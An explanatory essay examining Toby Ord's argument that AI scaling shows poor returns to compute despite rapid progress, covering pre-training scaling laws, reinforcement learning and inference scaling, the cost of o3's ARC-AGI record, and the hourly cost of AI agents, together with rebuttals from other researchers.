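# Toby Ord's scaling paradox: diminishing returns to compute and rapid AI progress

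## Why the scaling laws look poor while progress looks fast

AI systems have improved very fast since 2019, largely because developers trained each new one with far more computing power than the last. Yet developers were persuaded to spend the money by formulas that show very poor returns on it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, named this puzzle the scaling paradox in a January 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, which the research organisation Forethought hosts. He has since written a series on the theme.

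Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, clearly improved fast. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns from a vast body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers call the amount of calculation this takes "compute" and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. By Ord's figures, OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so each model took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ord recalled that GPT-3 had felt "worlds away from GPT-2" and that GPT-4 had felt like a real improvement again. He added that one would hope so, since a £70 bottle of wine ought to be noticeably better than a £1 bottle.

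### A million times the compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, and recorded the test loss of each. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 3 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 20.

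Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss follows a power law, which is to say that it varies as a fixed power of compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the compute (spent in the most efficient way) and C₀ a constant. To halve L, a developer has to multiply C by a factor k for which k^0.05 = 2. So k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is where Ord's figure of a million comes from. The chart in the 2020 paper shows the same relationship, with loss dropping from 6 to 3 over a million-fold range of compute. The increases needed in data or model size are smaller but still large. Loss varies as the amount of training data to the power −0.095 and as the number of parameters to the power −0.076, so halving it takes about 1,500 times the data or 9,000 times the parameters, provided nothing else limits the model.

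Ord finds the published chart deceptive. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, which would make any power law look like a steady decline. To correct for this, he defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

One step between GPT generations, a 70-fold increase in compute, lowers the loss by only about 19%, since 70^−0.05 is about 0.81. The 2020 formula gives a loss of 2.19 with GPT-2's compute, 1.77 with GPT-3's and 1.43 with GPT-4's. At those losses, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 11%, 17% and 24%. These numbers are only a guide, because the real models did not follow the formula's recipe exactly. Still, a gain of a few percentage points in predicting the next word went along with an obvious leap in ability.

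Ord compares this kind of scaling with problems that computer scientists call intractable because the resources they require grow too fast with the size of the problem. In polynomial growth, the resources grow as a fixed power of the size n. If a task takes n³ steps, for example, doubling n multiplies the number of steps by eight. In exponential growth, each unit added to n multiplies the number of steps. A thief who tries every code on a combination lock needs ten times as long for each extra digit. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial growth as roughly tractable and exponential growth as intractable, and they regard exponential growth as a sign of brute force.

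Strictly, a 20th power lies on the good side of the boundary. Ord replies that the boundary works in practice because computer scientists rarely encounter powers higher than 3. At the 20th power, doubling accuracy once takes a million times the compute, and doubling it twice takes a trillion times. He thinks better methods do little to change this, since they lower the constant in front of the formula but not the power.

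### The choice of measure

All of this depends on measuring a model's quality as 1 divided by its loss, which is only one possible choice. Loss is logarithmic, so when it falls from 6 to 3, the probability a model typically gives the correct token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Halving the loss again, to 1.5, raises that probability to about 1 in 4.5. On Ord's scale, accuracy doubles each time, but it is hard to say why the two improvements should count as equal. Ord himself told 80,000 Hours that the error score may be a bad measure, but he was interested in it because it had convinced people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, that scaling was the way forward.

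A more serious trouble is that loss cannot fall to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no reader, however clever, can know how a coin toss in a story came out before reading on. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their lines would have to flatten eventually. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

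L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the floor, their estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would suffer. The other terms are the penalties for a model of limited size and for a limited amount of training data.

Ord takes this paper as worse news still. Its curve of the best loss at each level of compute bends on logarithmic axes, where a power law would be straight, and he concludes that the compute required grows faster than any polynomial. For the total loss that is correct. But a floor by itself is enough to bend the line. As a model approaches 1.69 the total has nowhere left to go, even while the part of the error that training can remove keeps shrinking at the same rate as before. (Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that small models and large ones give somewhat different projections,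 so the floor may not account for the whole bend.)

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data. If a developer divides compute between them in the best proportions, the loss penalties for limited size and limited data both shrink as compute to the power −0.154, which is 0.34 × 0.28 divided by the sum of those exponents. Halving the removable loss, the part above the floor, therefore takes roughly 90 times the compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out that the published exponents are rounded, but the more exact 0.336 and 0.283 barely change the result.

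Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Its loss by the formula is about 1.94. Only 0.25 of that is above the floor, so no amount of compute could halve the total.

| Measure of error | Effect of 70 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, formula of Kaplan and colleagues | falls by 19% | about 1,000,000 times |
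| Loss above the floor, formula of Hoffmann and colleagues | falls by 48% | about 90 times |
| Total loss, formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, starting from Chinchilla | falls by 6% | impossible |

Excluding the unpredictability of text, a step between GPT generations removes nearly half of the error that training can remove, which makes the leap that users felt much less mysterious. Much of the millionfold increase in compute per halving came from counting that unpredictability as model error. This correction weakens Ord's case but doesn't eliminate it, because 90 times the compute per halving still amounts to a power of about 6.5, well above the 3 that he treats as the usual limit. The floor that unpredictability sets on error is also a fitted constant, not a direct observation. If the true floor is lower, more error remains to be removed and the returns look worse again.

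Chinchilla also gives some idea of how much a small change in loss can matter. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. By the formula, this cut the total loss by under 3%, from 1.99 to 1.94. The score on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, more than a year later, to reach 63.4%.

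Averages like this hide a lot of variation between tasks. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects. More generally, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe how some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse while loss falls smoothly with scale. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, give one reason why loss is only a partial guide to performance. Loss depends on the probability a model gives the right token, regardless of whether a wrong token ranked higher, but the ranking determines the output of a model that always picks its top choice.

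Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no better measure exists that could settle the matter. Measuring the size of an improvement requires a scale with equal units, like a thermometer, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Test scores don't have equal units. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has good units and correlates with intelligence, though nobody thinks that someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as clever.

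Ord is just as critical of the measures that make progress look explosive. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. It was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes were equal units of capability, that update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

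Lewis's argument seriously weakens Ord's, because Lewis thinks we cannot answer "what are the returns to scale?" without equal units. Even whether the required compute grows polynomially or exponentially depends on how we measure quality. If we count doublings of accuracy instead of accuracy itself, the same 20th power becomes an exponential. The claim that progress is fast is weakened equally, because it is also about the size of improvements. Ord can still rely on the order of the models and the compute each one took, since compute does have equal units and a true zero. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, and each step took about 70 times the compute. Lewis prefers, without enthusiasm, to measure AI by its economic effects, and Ord's way out of the paradox leads in the same direction.

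### Progress per year and progress per dollar

Ord explains the puzzle by separating progress over time from progress per unit of resource. He cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Ten quadruplings make 2²⁰, or about a million, so at that pace the million-fold increase takes ten years and a 70-fold step takes about three. Loss then falls by about 7% a year on the 2020 formula, and loss above the floor falls by about 19% a year on the 2022 one. The improvement is steady as long as compute keeps quadrupling every year. Ord admires the logistics of building at such speed but counts it as growth in the resources used, not as progress per unit of resource.

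Developers could do this because at first they had so much room to increase their spending. Ord suggests that an academic computer scientist who saw the 2020 chart would have realised that good performance needed a larger experiment than any department had ever run, and would have looked for another approach. The pioneers of scaling saw that a company could raise the money. But the room to spend more is finite. The field has already increased compute a million-fold and would need to do so again for the next halving of total loss. Ord told 80,000 Hours that by the halving after that, it is probably "game over".

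People on both sides of this debate mean different things by "diminishing returns." *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a 2024 blog entry, uses the phrase only for results that fall short of the known power laws. For Ord, returns diminish even when the laws hold perfectly. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he told readers he was generally neutral on whether the laws will continue to hold. He claims that adding chips to pre-training is becoming a less effective way to get more useful systems.

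Ord's example to 80,000 Hours was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and, according to press reports, disappointed OpenAI. Under the 2020 formula, ten times the compute lowers total loss by 11%, compared with 19% for a full step between generations. A smaller leap was therefore to be expected even without the kink in the curve that Ord inferred.

Whether the spending makes sense depends on what the extra quality is worth, and Ord leaves that question open. A system able to replace more than half of human labour could repay costs thousands of times larger than those of any earlier experiment. Even with far less capable systems, income might grow much faster than measured quality. If income grew faster than compute, each additional dollar would earn more than the last, which would explain why a handful of companies each invest as much as they can. But if each tenfold increase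 in compute brought in only five times the revenue, investors would eventually stop paying. OpenAI's compute and revenue have grown at similar rates, but Ord doubts that this settles the question, since the revenue may be paying for the compute.

AI systems may also become good enough to do AI research. Ord compares scaling to a costly climb to the bottom of an escalator. Once there, the systems could find more efficient methods by themselves and ride up some number of floors before the process levels off. In that case, poor returns to scaling would matter only if the money ran out before the systems reached that point.

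Ord finally suggests that such inefficient scaling may be a sign that a much better method remains to be found. Humans reach general intelligence without reading an entire internet. If someone discovered a learning method with better returns, the industry could apply it at once in the data centres built for the inefficient one, and capabilities might jump. Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that both exponents in their scaling law were below one half and urged future researchers to raise them. If both were one half, halving the loss above the floor would take 16 times the compute instead of 90 times.

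*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) observes that people differ widely in ability but only slightly in brain size, whereas the scaling laws would call for very large differences in size. If brains obey anything like these laws, something other than size must explain much of the difference in ability.

More recent theory is less encouraging. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how quickly loss falls with more data from two properties of the text alone: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks with more context. Their predictions closely matched the results for two kinds of transformer on two collections of text. If the exponent depends on the language and not on the learner, a new architecture could make training more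 efficient at every scale without changing the exponent. But they tested only transformers, the design that nearly all current language models share, so a very different kind of learner might have a better exponent.

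## What developers' charts show about longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues published the formulas behind their curves, so anyone can check Ord's interpretation of them. Since late 2024 developers have increasingly relied on two other ways of using compute to make models more capable, about which they have disclosed much less. One is reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks, such as maths problems, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The other is inference scaling, which means spending more compute each time someone uses the model, mostly by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

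OpenAI presented longer reasoning and reinforcement learning (RL) in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. It plotted o1's score on AIME, an American school maths competition, against RL compute in one chart and inference compute in another. OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. Ord draws many of his conclusions about the new methods from measuring slopes on these charts and a few similar ones.

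### Straight lines on a log-x chart

The score climbs in a nearly straight line on both charts, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute instead of adding to it. The line therefore means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

and every further b points take ten times the compute. Ord coined the name "log-x chart" for this format in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), another essay that Forethought hosts, because people easily confuse the official terms, "linear-log" and "log-linear". Usually the vertical axis is the logarithmic one, as in the familiar chart of Moore's law, where a straight line understates exponential growth in what chips can do. On a log-x chart a straight line understates exponential growth in the bill.

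The compute required also grows like this when a model repeatedly attempts the same problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Ord points out that their curves, too, look roughly straight between about 20% and 80%. This is because a model that solves a problem with probability p on one attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gets close to 1 when k is a few times 1/p. In a benchmark where p is 1 in 10 for some problems, 1 in 100 for others and 1 in 1,000 for the hardest, a few dozen attempts are enough for the easiest group, and each harder group needs ten times as many as the one before. If the groups are about equally large, the score rises in a straight line on a log-x chart.

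So we can't tell from the shape of the line whether o1 is better than brute force. Ord guessed that it is, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop it otherwise. In practice, repeated sampling only helps where someone can easily check which of a thousand answers is right, whereas a reasoning model has to choose an answer itself.

Ord is not very impressed when a new model only moves the curve to the left, because that reduces an exponentially growing compute requirement by a constant factor. He would rather see a higher ceiling or a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, which doubles the slope on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. He also cites a chart from METR, an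 organisation that evaluates AI models, of scores on machine-learning research tasks under different time budgets. The human curve rises much more steeply than those of the language models.

The choice of units matters here too, as in the previous section. A percentage score stops at 100, so these straight lines are the middle of S-curves, as Ord acknowledges. If we measure the odds of success instead, going from 20% to 80% is a 16-fold gain, from 1:4 to 4:1. If that takes 100 times the compute, and the S-curve is logistic (the simplest kind), the compute required grows only as the 1.7th power of the odds. That is comfortably tractable by the standard Ord applied to pre-training, though the customer pays the same for a higher score whichever unit we use.

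### The price of o3's record

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models did very badly at it for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

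Many observers saw this as an astonishing jump, since o1 had reached only 32% a few months earlier. Ord objected that the expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheap version of o1. By the estimate he used, it cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Epoch AI's best estimates were that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while compute itself became 1.4 times cheaper. Together these reduce costs about fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Ord therefore thought OpenAI had given an early view of what would be affordable in 2030, and that anyone who read it as three months of progress would overestimate what came next. Allowing for the uncertainty, he guessed that AI systems would beat 88% at human cost in "less than 6 years".

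OpenAI had not disclosed the price of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate it. Its original estimate was about $3,400 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a comparable model, which raised its estimates about tenfold. Ord (2025) remarked in a thread that many people had assured him the price would soon come down, but it had now gone up to roughly $30,000. On the revised chart o3 barely rose above the trend of the o1 models, and he thought that its training on 75% of the public practice puzzles could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by the much smaller o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute. He also calculated that o3 had written about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, while his ten-year-old needed about four minutes.

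Most of that increase disappeared in December 2025, when ARC Prize recalculated using the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and arrived at $4,560 per puzzle for the large run and $26 for the small one. Even these figures apply a list price to a version of o3 that OpenAI never released. The Decoder reported that the version that went on sale in April 2025 scored only 41% at its low setting.

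Other models closed the gap in little more than a year. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis*, a forum comment, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview matched o3 in November 2025, at a presumed $44 per puzzle. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) took the next two results below from ARC Prize's leaderboard for *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's announcement of the last result in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

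| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Estimates of what a human costs vary. Ord said $3, ARC Prize had paid people about $5, and Vahdati and colleagues valued one or two minutes of work at median wages at $0.30 to $0.60. Opus 4.6 cost less than the two higher figures about thirteen months after Ord's essay, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell within the lowest range. Ord's estimate of "less than 6 years" was therefore right, but costs fell much faster than the fourfold yearly drop he assumed, which would have brought $3,000 down to only about $670 in that time. Most of the models in ARC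 Prize's *Results* since June 2026 scored above 88%, including smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

Part of this fall in cost comes from how expensive o3's large run was. As Vahdati and colleagues note, its last 12 percentage points had multiplied the cost by 175, so later developers could save a great deal just by making fewer attempts. The small run, which scored 75.7% for $26, is a fairer starting point. According to the same forum comment, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 eleven months later, which is still a 50-fold fall.

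Practice on this type of puzzle probably explains some of the rest. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes frontier models have trained on huge numbers of tasks resembling its first two tests, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3, which used the test's number codes for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them. But o3 had also been trained on such puzzles, so this affects both ends of the comparison. The gains also extend beyond the old format. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and frontier models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, using a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

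Ord was right that o3's score, given its price, was a poor measure of three months' progress, but he expected too little from moving the curve to the left. Although a constant factor is a modest gain if it comes once, the curve moved by a factor of more than 1,000 within fourteen months, enough to cancel out three tenfold steps along the horizontal axis.

### Longer reasoning or better training

A reasoning model differs from the model it was built from because RL has changed how it reasons and because it reasons for longer. Developers pay for RL once, but for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord tried to separate these two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), using Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6.

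For each benchmark, Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's score at several output lengths and drew a straight line through the points on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. He then extended the line to Sonnet 3.6's typical answer length. The gap between the line and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. He attributes the rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to longer reasoning.

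| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard maths problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice maths competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote up to 30 times as much to gain the 28 points on MATH. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested an even split between RL and longer reasoning, based on Sonnet 3.7's performance with thinking mode off. But in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so their figure for RL included some of the benefit of length. Ord's method corrects for this.

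The calculation assumes that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 on Sonnet 3.6, which outsiders cannot confirm. If the true base model was better than Sonnet 3.6, some of the apparent RL gain came from that model and RL's share is even smaller, so an error here would probably strengthen Ord's conclusion. The assumption of a straight line is weaker, particularly on the mock AIME, where Sonnet 3.6 scored close to zero and an S-curve would fit better. But Ord found that RL's share is still the smaller one with any reasonable S-curve.

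The percentages measure where the cost falls, not how much a developer would lose by skipping RL. Without RL, Sonnet 3.6 could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and Ord himself says that RL made the longer reasoning productive. The percentages also come from a single pair of models from one company, early in the history of reasoning models. Ord wanted to repeat the comparison between successive generations of reasoning models, but public data would also reflect every other improvement that developers made in the meantime.

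### What more reinforcement learning buys

Later that month, Ord returned to the two o1 charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* He inferred from the spacing of the axes that both covered a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so he concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement. An improvement that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

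Ord's figure of 10,000 matches a logistic curve. On that curve, going from one third to two thirds quadruples the odds of success, which takes 100 times the compute. Going from 20% to 80% quadruples the odds twice, so it takes 100 × 100 times the compute. A straight line only approximates this S-curve and gives a smaller figure. At 33 points per 100-fold increase, a rise of 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord also used a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, in which four tenfold increases in RL compute raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

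| Chart | RL compute for a rise from 20% to 80%, straight line | The same, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1: 33% to 66% for 100 times the compute | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o3: 26% to 88% for 10,000 times the compute | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

Ord's figure of 10,000 is thus near the top of the range, though every figure in the table is at least 40 times the 100-fold increase required for inference. Comparisons between models gave him some further support. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks similar, but Ord had to guess the amount of RL, so this comparison adds little support.

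RL's inefficiency makes sense because the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token of text. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Developers could ignore this as long as RL was a tiny part of training. If RL uses a fraction r of the compute spent on pre-training, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r). When r is 0.01, the total grows by a factor of about 1.1. That increase is well worth it if it improves the model as much as tripling its reasoning tokens would, because the developer saves those extra tokens on every question. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, r is 1 and the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested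 that xAI had already reached this point, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close. He expected perhaps one more jump from RL that added little to total training compute, and none after that.

To show how much the next stage would cost, Ord asked how much RL it would take to match a step between GPT generations, which he took as roughly 100 times the pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them by Epoch AI, put the equivalent increase in inference at about 1,000 times. By Ord's estimate, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would need a million times the compute. He calculated that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the one that housed them all. The million is much less certain than his estimate that RL needs 10,000 times the compute to match a 100-fold increase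 in inference, because any error in the slope grows with each further tenfold step. If RL needs 4,300 times instead of 10,000, the same reasoning gives about 300,000 instead of a million, which would still be unaffordable.

The more serious doubt is whether the slope of o1's line applies to RL in general. Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with Ord that inference often seems the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But he objects that the estimate relies on a few points from charts without numbers, and that the slope depends on the training method. In one study he cites, an improved RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on comparable benchmarks, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope of o1's line would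 halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, which would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100 and make RL as efficient as inference. Denain thinks considerable progress since o3 is likely, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little.

He also notes that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking. More inference cannot substitute for RL on these tasks, so comparing the two on a maths test, where both can improve scores, will undervalue RL.

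Research in 2026 has made RL more predictable but has not settled how much RL compute a given improvement takes. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites work by Khatri and colleagues, who could predict a model's final accuracy from the early part of its RL run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) builds on the same work, which describes the gains as an S-curve with a ceiling that a given model would not pass even with unlimited RL. The paper adds that pre-training loss strongly predicts how well a model performs after a given amount of RL. This complicates Ord's calculations, which treat pre-training and RL separately, because a better base model also gets more out of the RL that follows.

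In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether scaling trends predict the results of larger runs, though they used small agents that play video games, not language models. They gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, based on how often one outscored another on the same version of a game. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the ratings rose in a straight line, gaining 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in the game Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The trend held for runs up to 100 times larger than those used to fit it. The agents' raw game scores did not extrapolate reliably.

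On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 241 points means winning about 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Elo is already logarithmic, so a straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute, which Ord would read as exponential growth in the compute required, means that the odds of winning follow a power law in compute. The Google DeepMind team also found that the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, and it doubts that every RL environment has a scaling law. That is a good reason not to assume that a slope measured on one maths competition in 2024 shows how much compute RL needs everywhere.

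## What it costs to run AI agents

An ARC-AGI puzzle or a competition problem takes a person minutes, but the commercial hopes for AI rest mostly on agents, which are models that carry out longer jobs by running programs, reading the results and trying again. METR estimates each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, from about 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, and the best agents have since reached many hours.

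METR's headline figures leave out cost. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked how much of the trend came from spending more on each task. He noted that over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and wrote about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so compute per task may have grown 400 million-fold while the tasks became only a few thousand times longer. Researchers also made models far cheaper to run, so this calculation can't answer Ord's question, but it does give a reason to ask it.

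### Ord's hourly rate

Ord proposed measuring an agent's cost by the hour, as with a contractor. The hourly cost is the cost of running the agent on a task at its time horizon, divided by that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a person would need for the task, not the hours the agent takes. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same, and so does the comparison with human wages. If the cost per task grows faster than that, the best agents become less competitive even as the time horizons METR measures keep growing, and the trend, like Formula 1, starts to show what is possible at any price.

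He first asked METR for its spending on each model. METR explained that this would mislead him, because it keeps an agent running until performance has clearly stopped improving and doesn't much mind how far past that point it goes. So Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the cost per task. Both axes are logarithmic. Since

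log(horizon) = log(cost) − log(hourly cost)

all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost such line that still touched its curve. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, is where the model works most cheaply per hour. Below it, each extra 1% of spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less.

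The curve of time horizon against spending eventually flattens. Ord marked a saturation point where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He concedes that a tenth is arbitrary, but this point is closer to what METR's headline figures measure.

Human engineers cost $120 an hour on this chart. The models' hourly costs at their sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Near the plateau, Grok 4's hourly cost rose to $13, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, or about $525 for a task it would fail half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones, so a task less than three times as long cost roughly 24 times as much.

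Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend could be used to forecast when agents will first be able to do a task, but paying them to do it would make sense only later, and that delay would grow over time.

Ord acknowledged that the chart covers few models and that he judged the correlation by eye, without fitting a line or plotting hourly cost against release date. He also noted that some curves jump at the end because the model gave its answer only then, which makes it hard to say where they flatten. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive model, and he suspected that o3 and GPT-5 actually cost several times less. This is a serious problem because those two models make the trend look steep.

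### What the successful runs cost

Longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI agent does them, so rising costs are a disadvantage for agents only if they rise faster than a person's would. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches the opposite conclusion to Ord's. Redwood's blog followed it in 2026 with a detailed reanalysis of METR's data.

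METR publishes the number of tokens an agent used in each run and the cost of a person doing the same task. Multiplying the tokens by the model's list price gives the cost of the run. The reanalysis compared the two costs for each model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its horizon. Current models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate of $120. This percentage showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

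A second test measured how fast horizons grow when spending is capped. A task counted as done only if the agent succeeded and stayed within a set fraction of the human cost, and the horizon was the estimated length of the longest task an agent could do on those terms half the time. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/4 or 1/32 of the human cost. If heavy spending had driven the trend, the tight caps should have slowed it a lot.

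Ord got such different numbers from the same organisation's data because the horizontal axis of his chart shows a cap on what an agent may spend on any one task, and METR counted every run still unfinished at the cap as a failure. Few runs reach the cap. GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a cap of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range.

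The gap arises because METR estimates the horizon from tasks of every length. Raising GPT-5's cap above $10 mostly let it finish some tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Those successes raise the whole fitted curve, which moves its 50% point even though that point is at a much shorter task length. Ord then divides roughly the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across models, the same procedure gave hourly rates between 9 and 64 times the median cost of actual successes. An error that varies this much between models could easily create or hide a trend.

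This is a strong objection, and it largely undermines the $350 figure. But the 3% figure is biased too, since it covers only successful runs, and agents probably succeed most often on cheap tasks. Customers also pay for failures. At a 50% success rate, an agent fails once on average for every success, so if failures and successes cost the same, each completed task costs 6% of what a human would. If each failure cost ten times as much as a success, that would rise to 33%. Including failed runs raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but barely changed most others. The prices are also approximate, because METR's records don't separate input tokens from the more expensive output tokens, so the reanalysis averaged the two prices.

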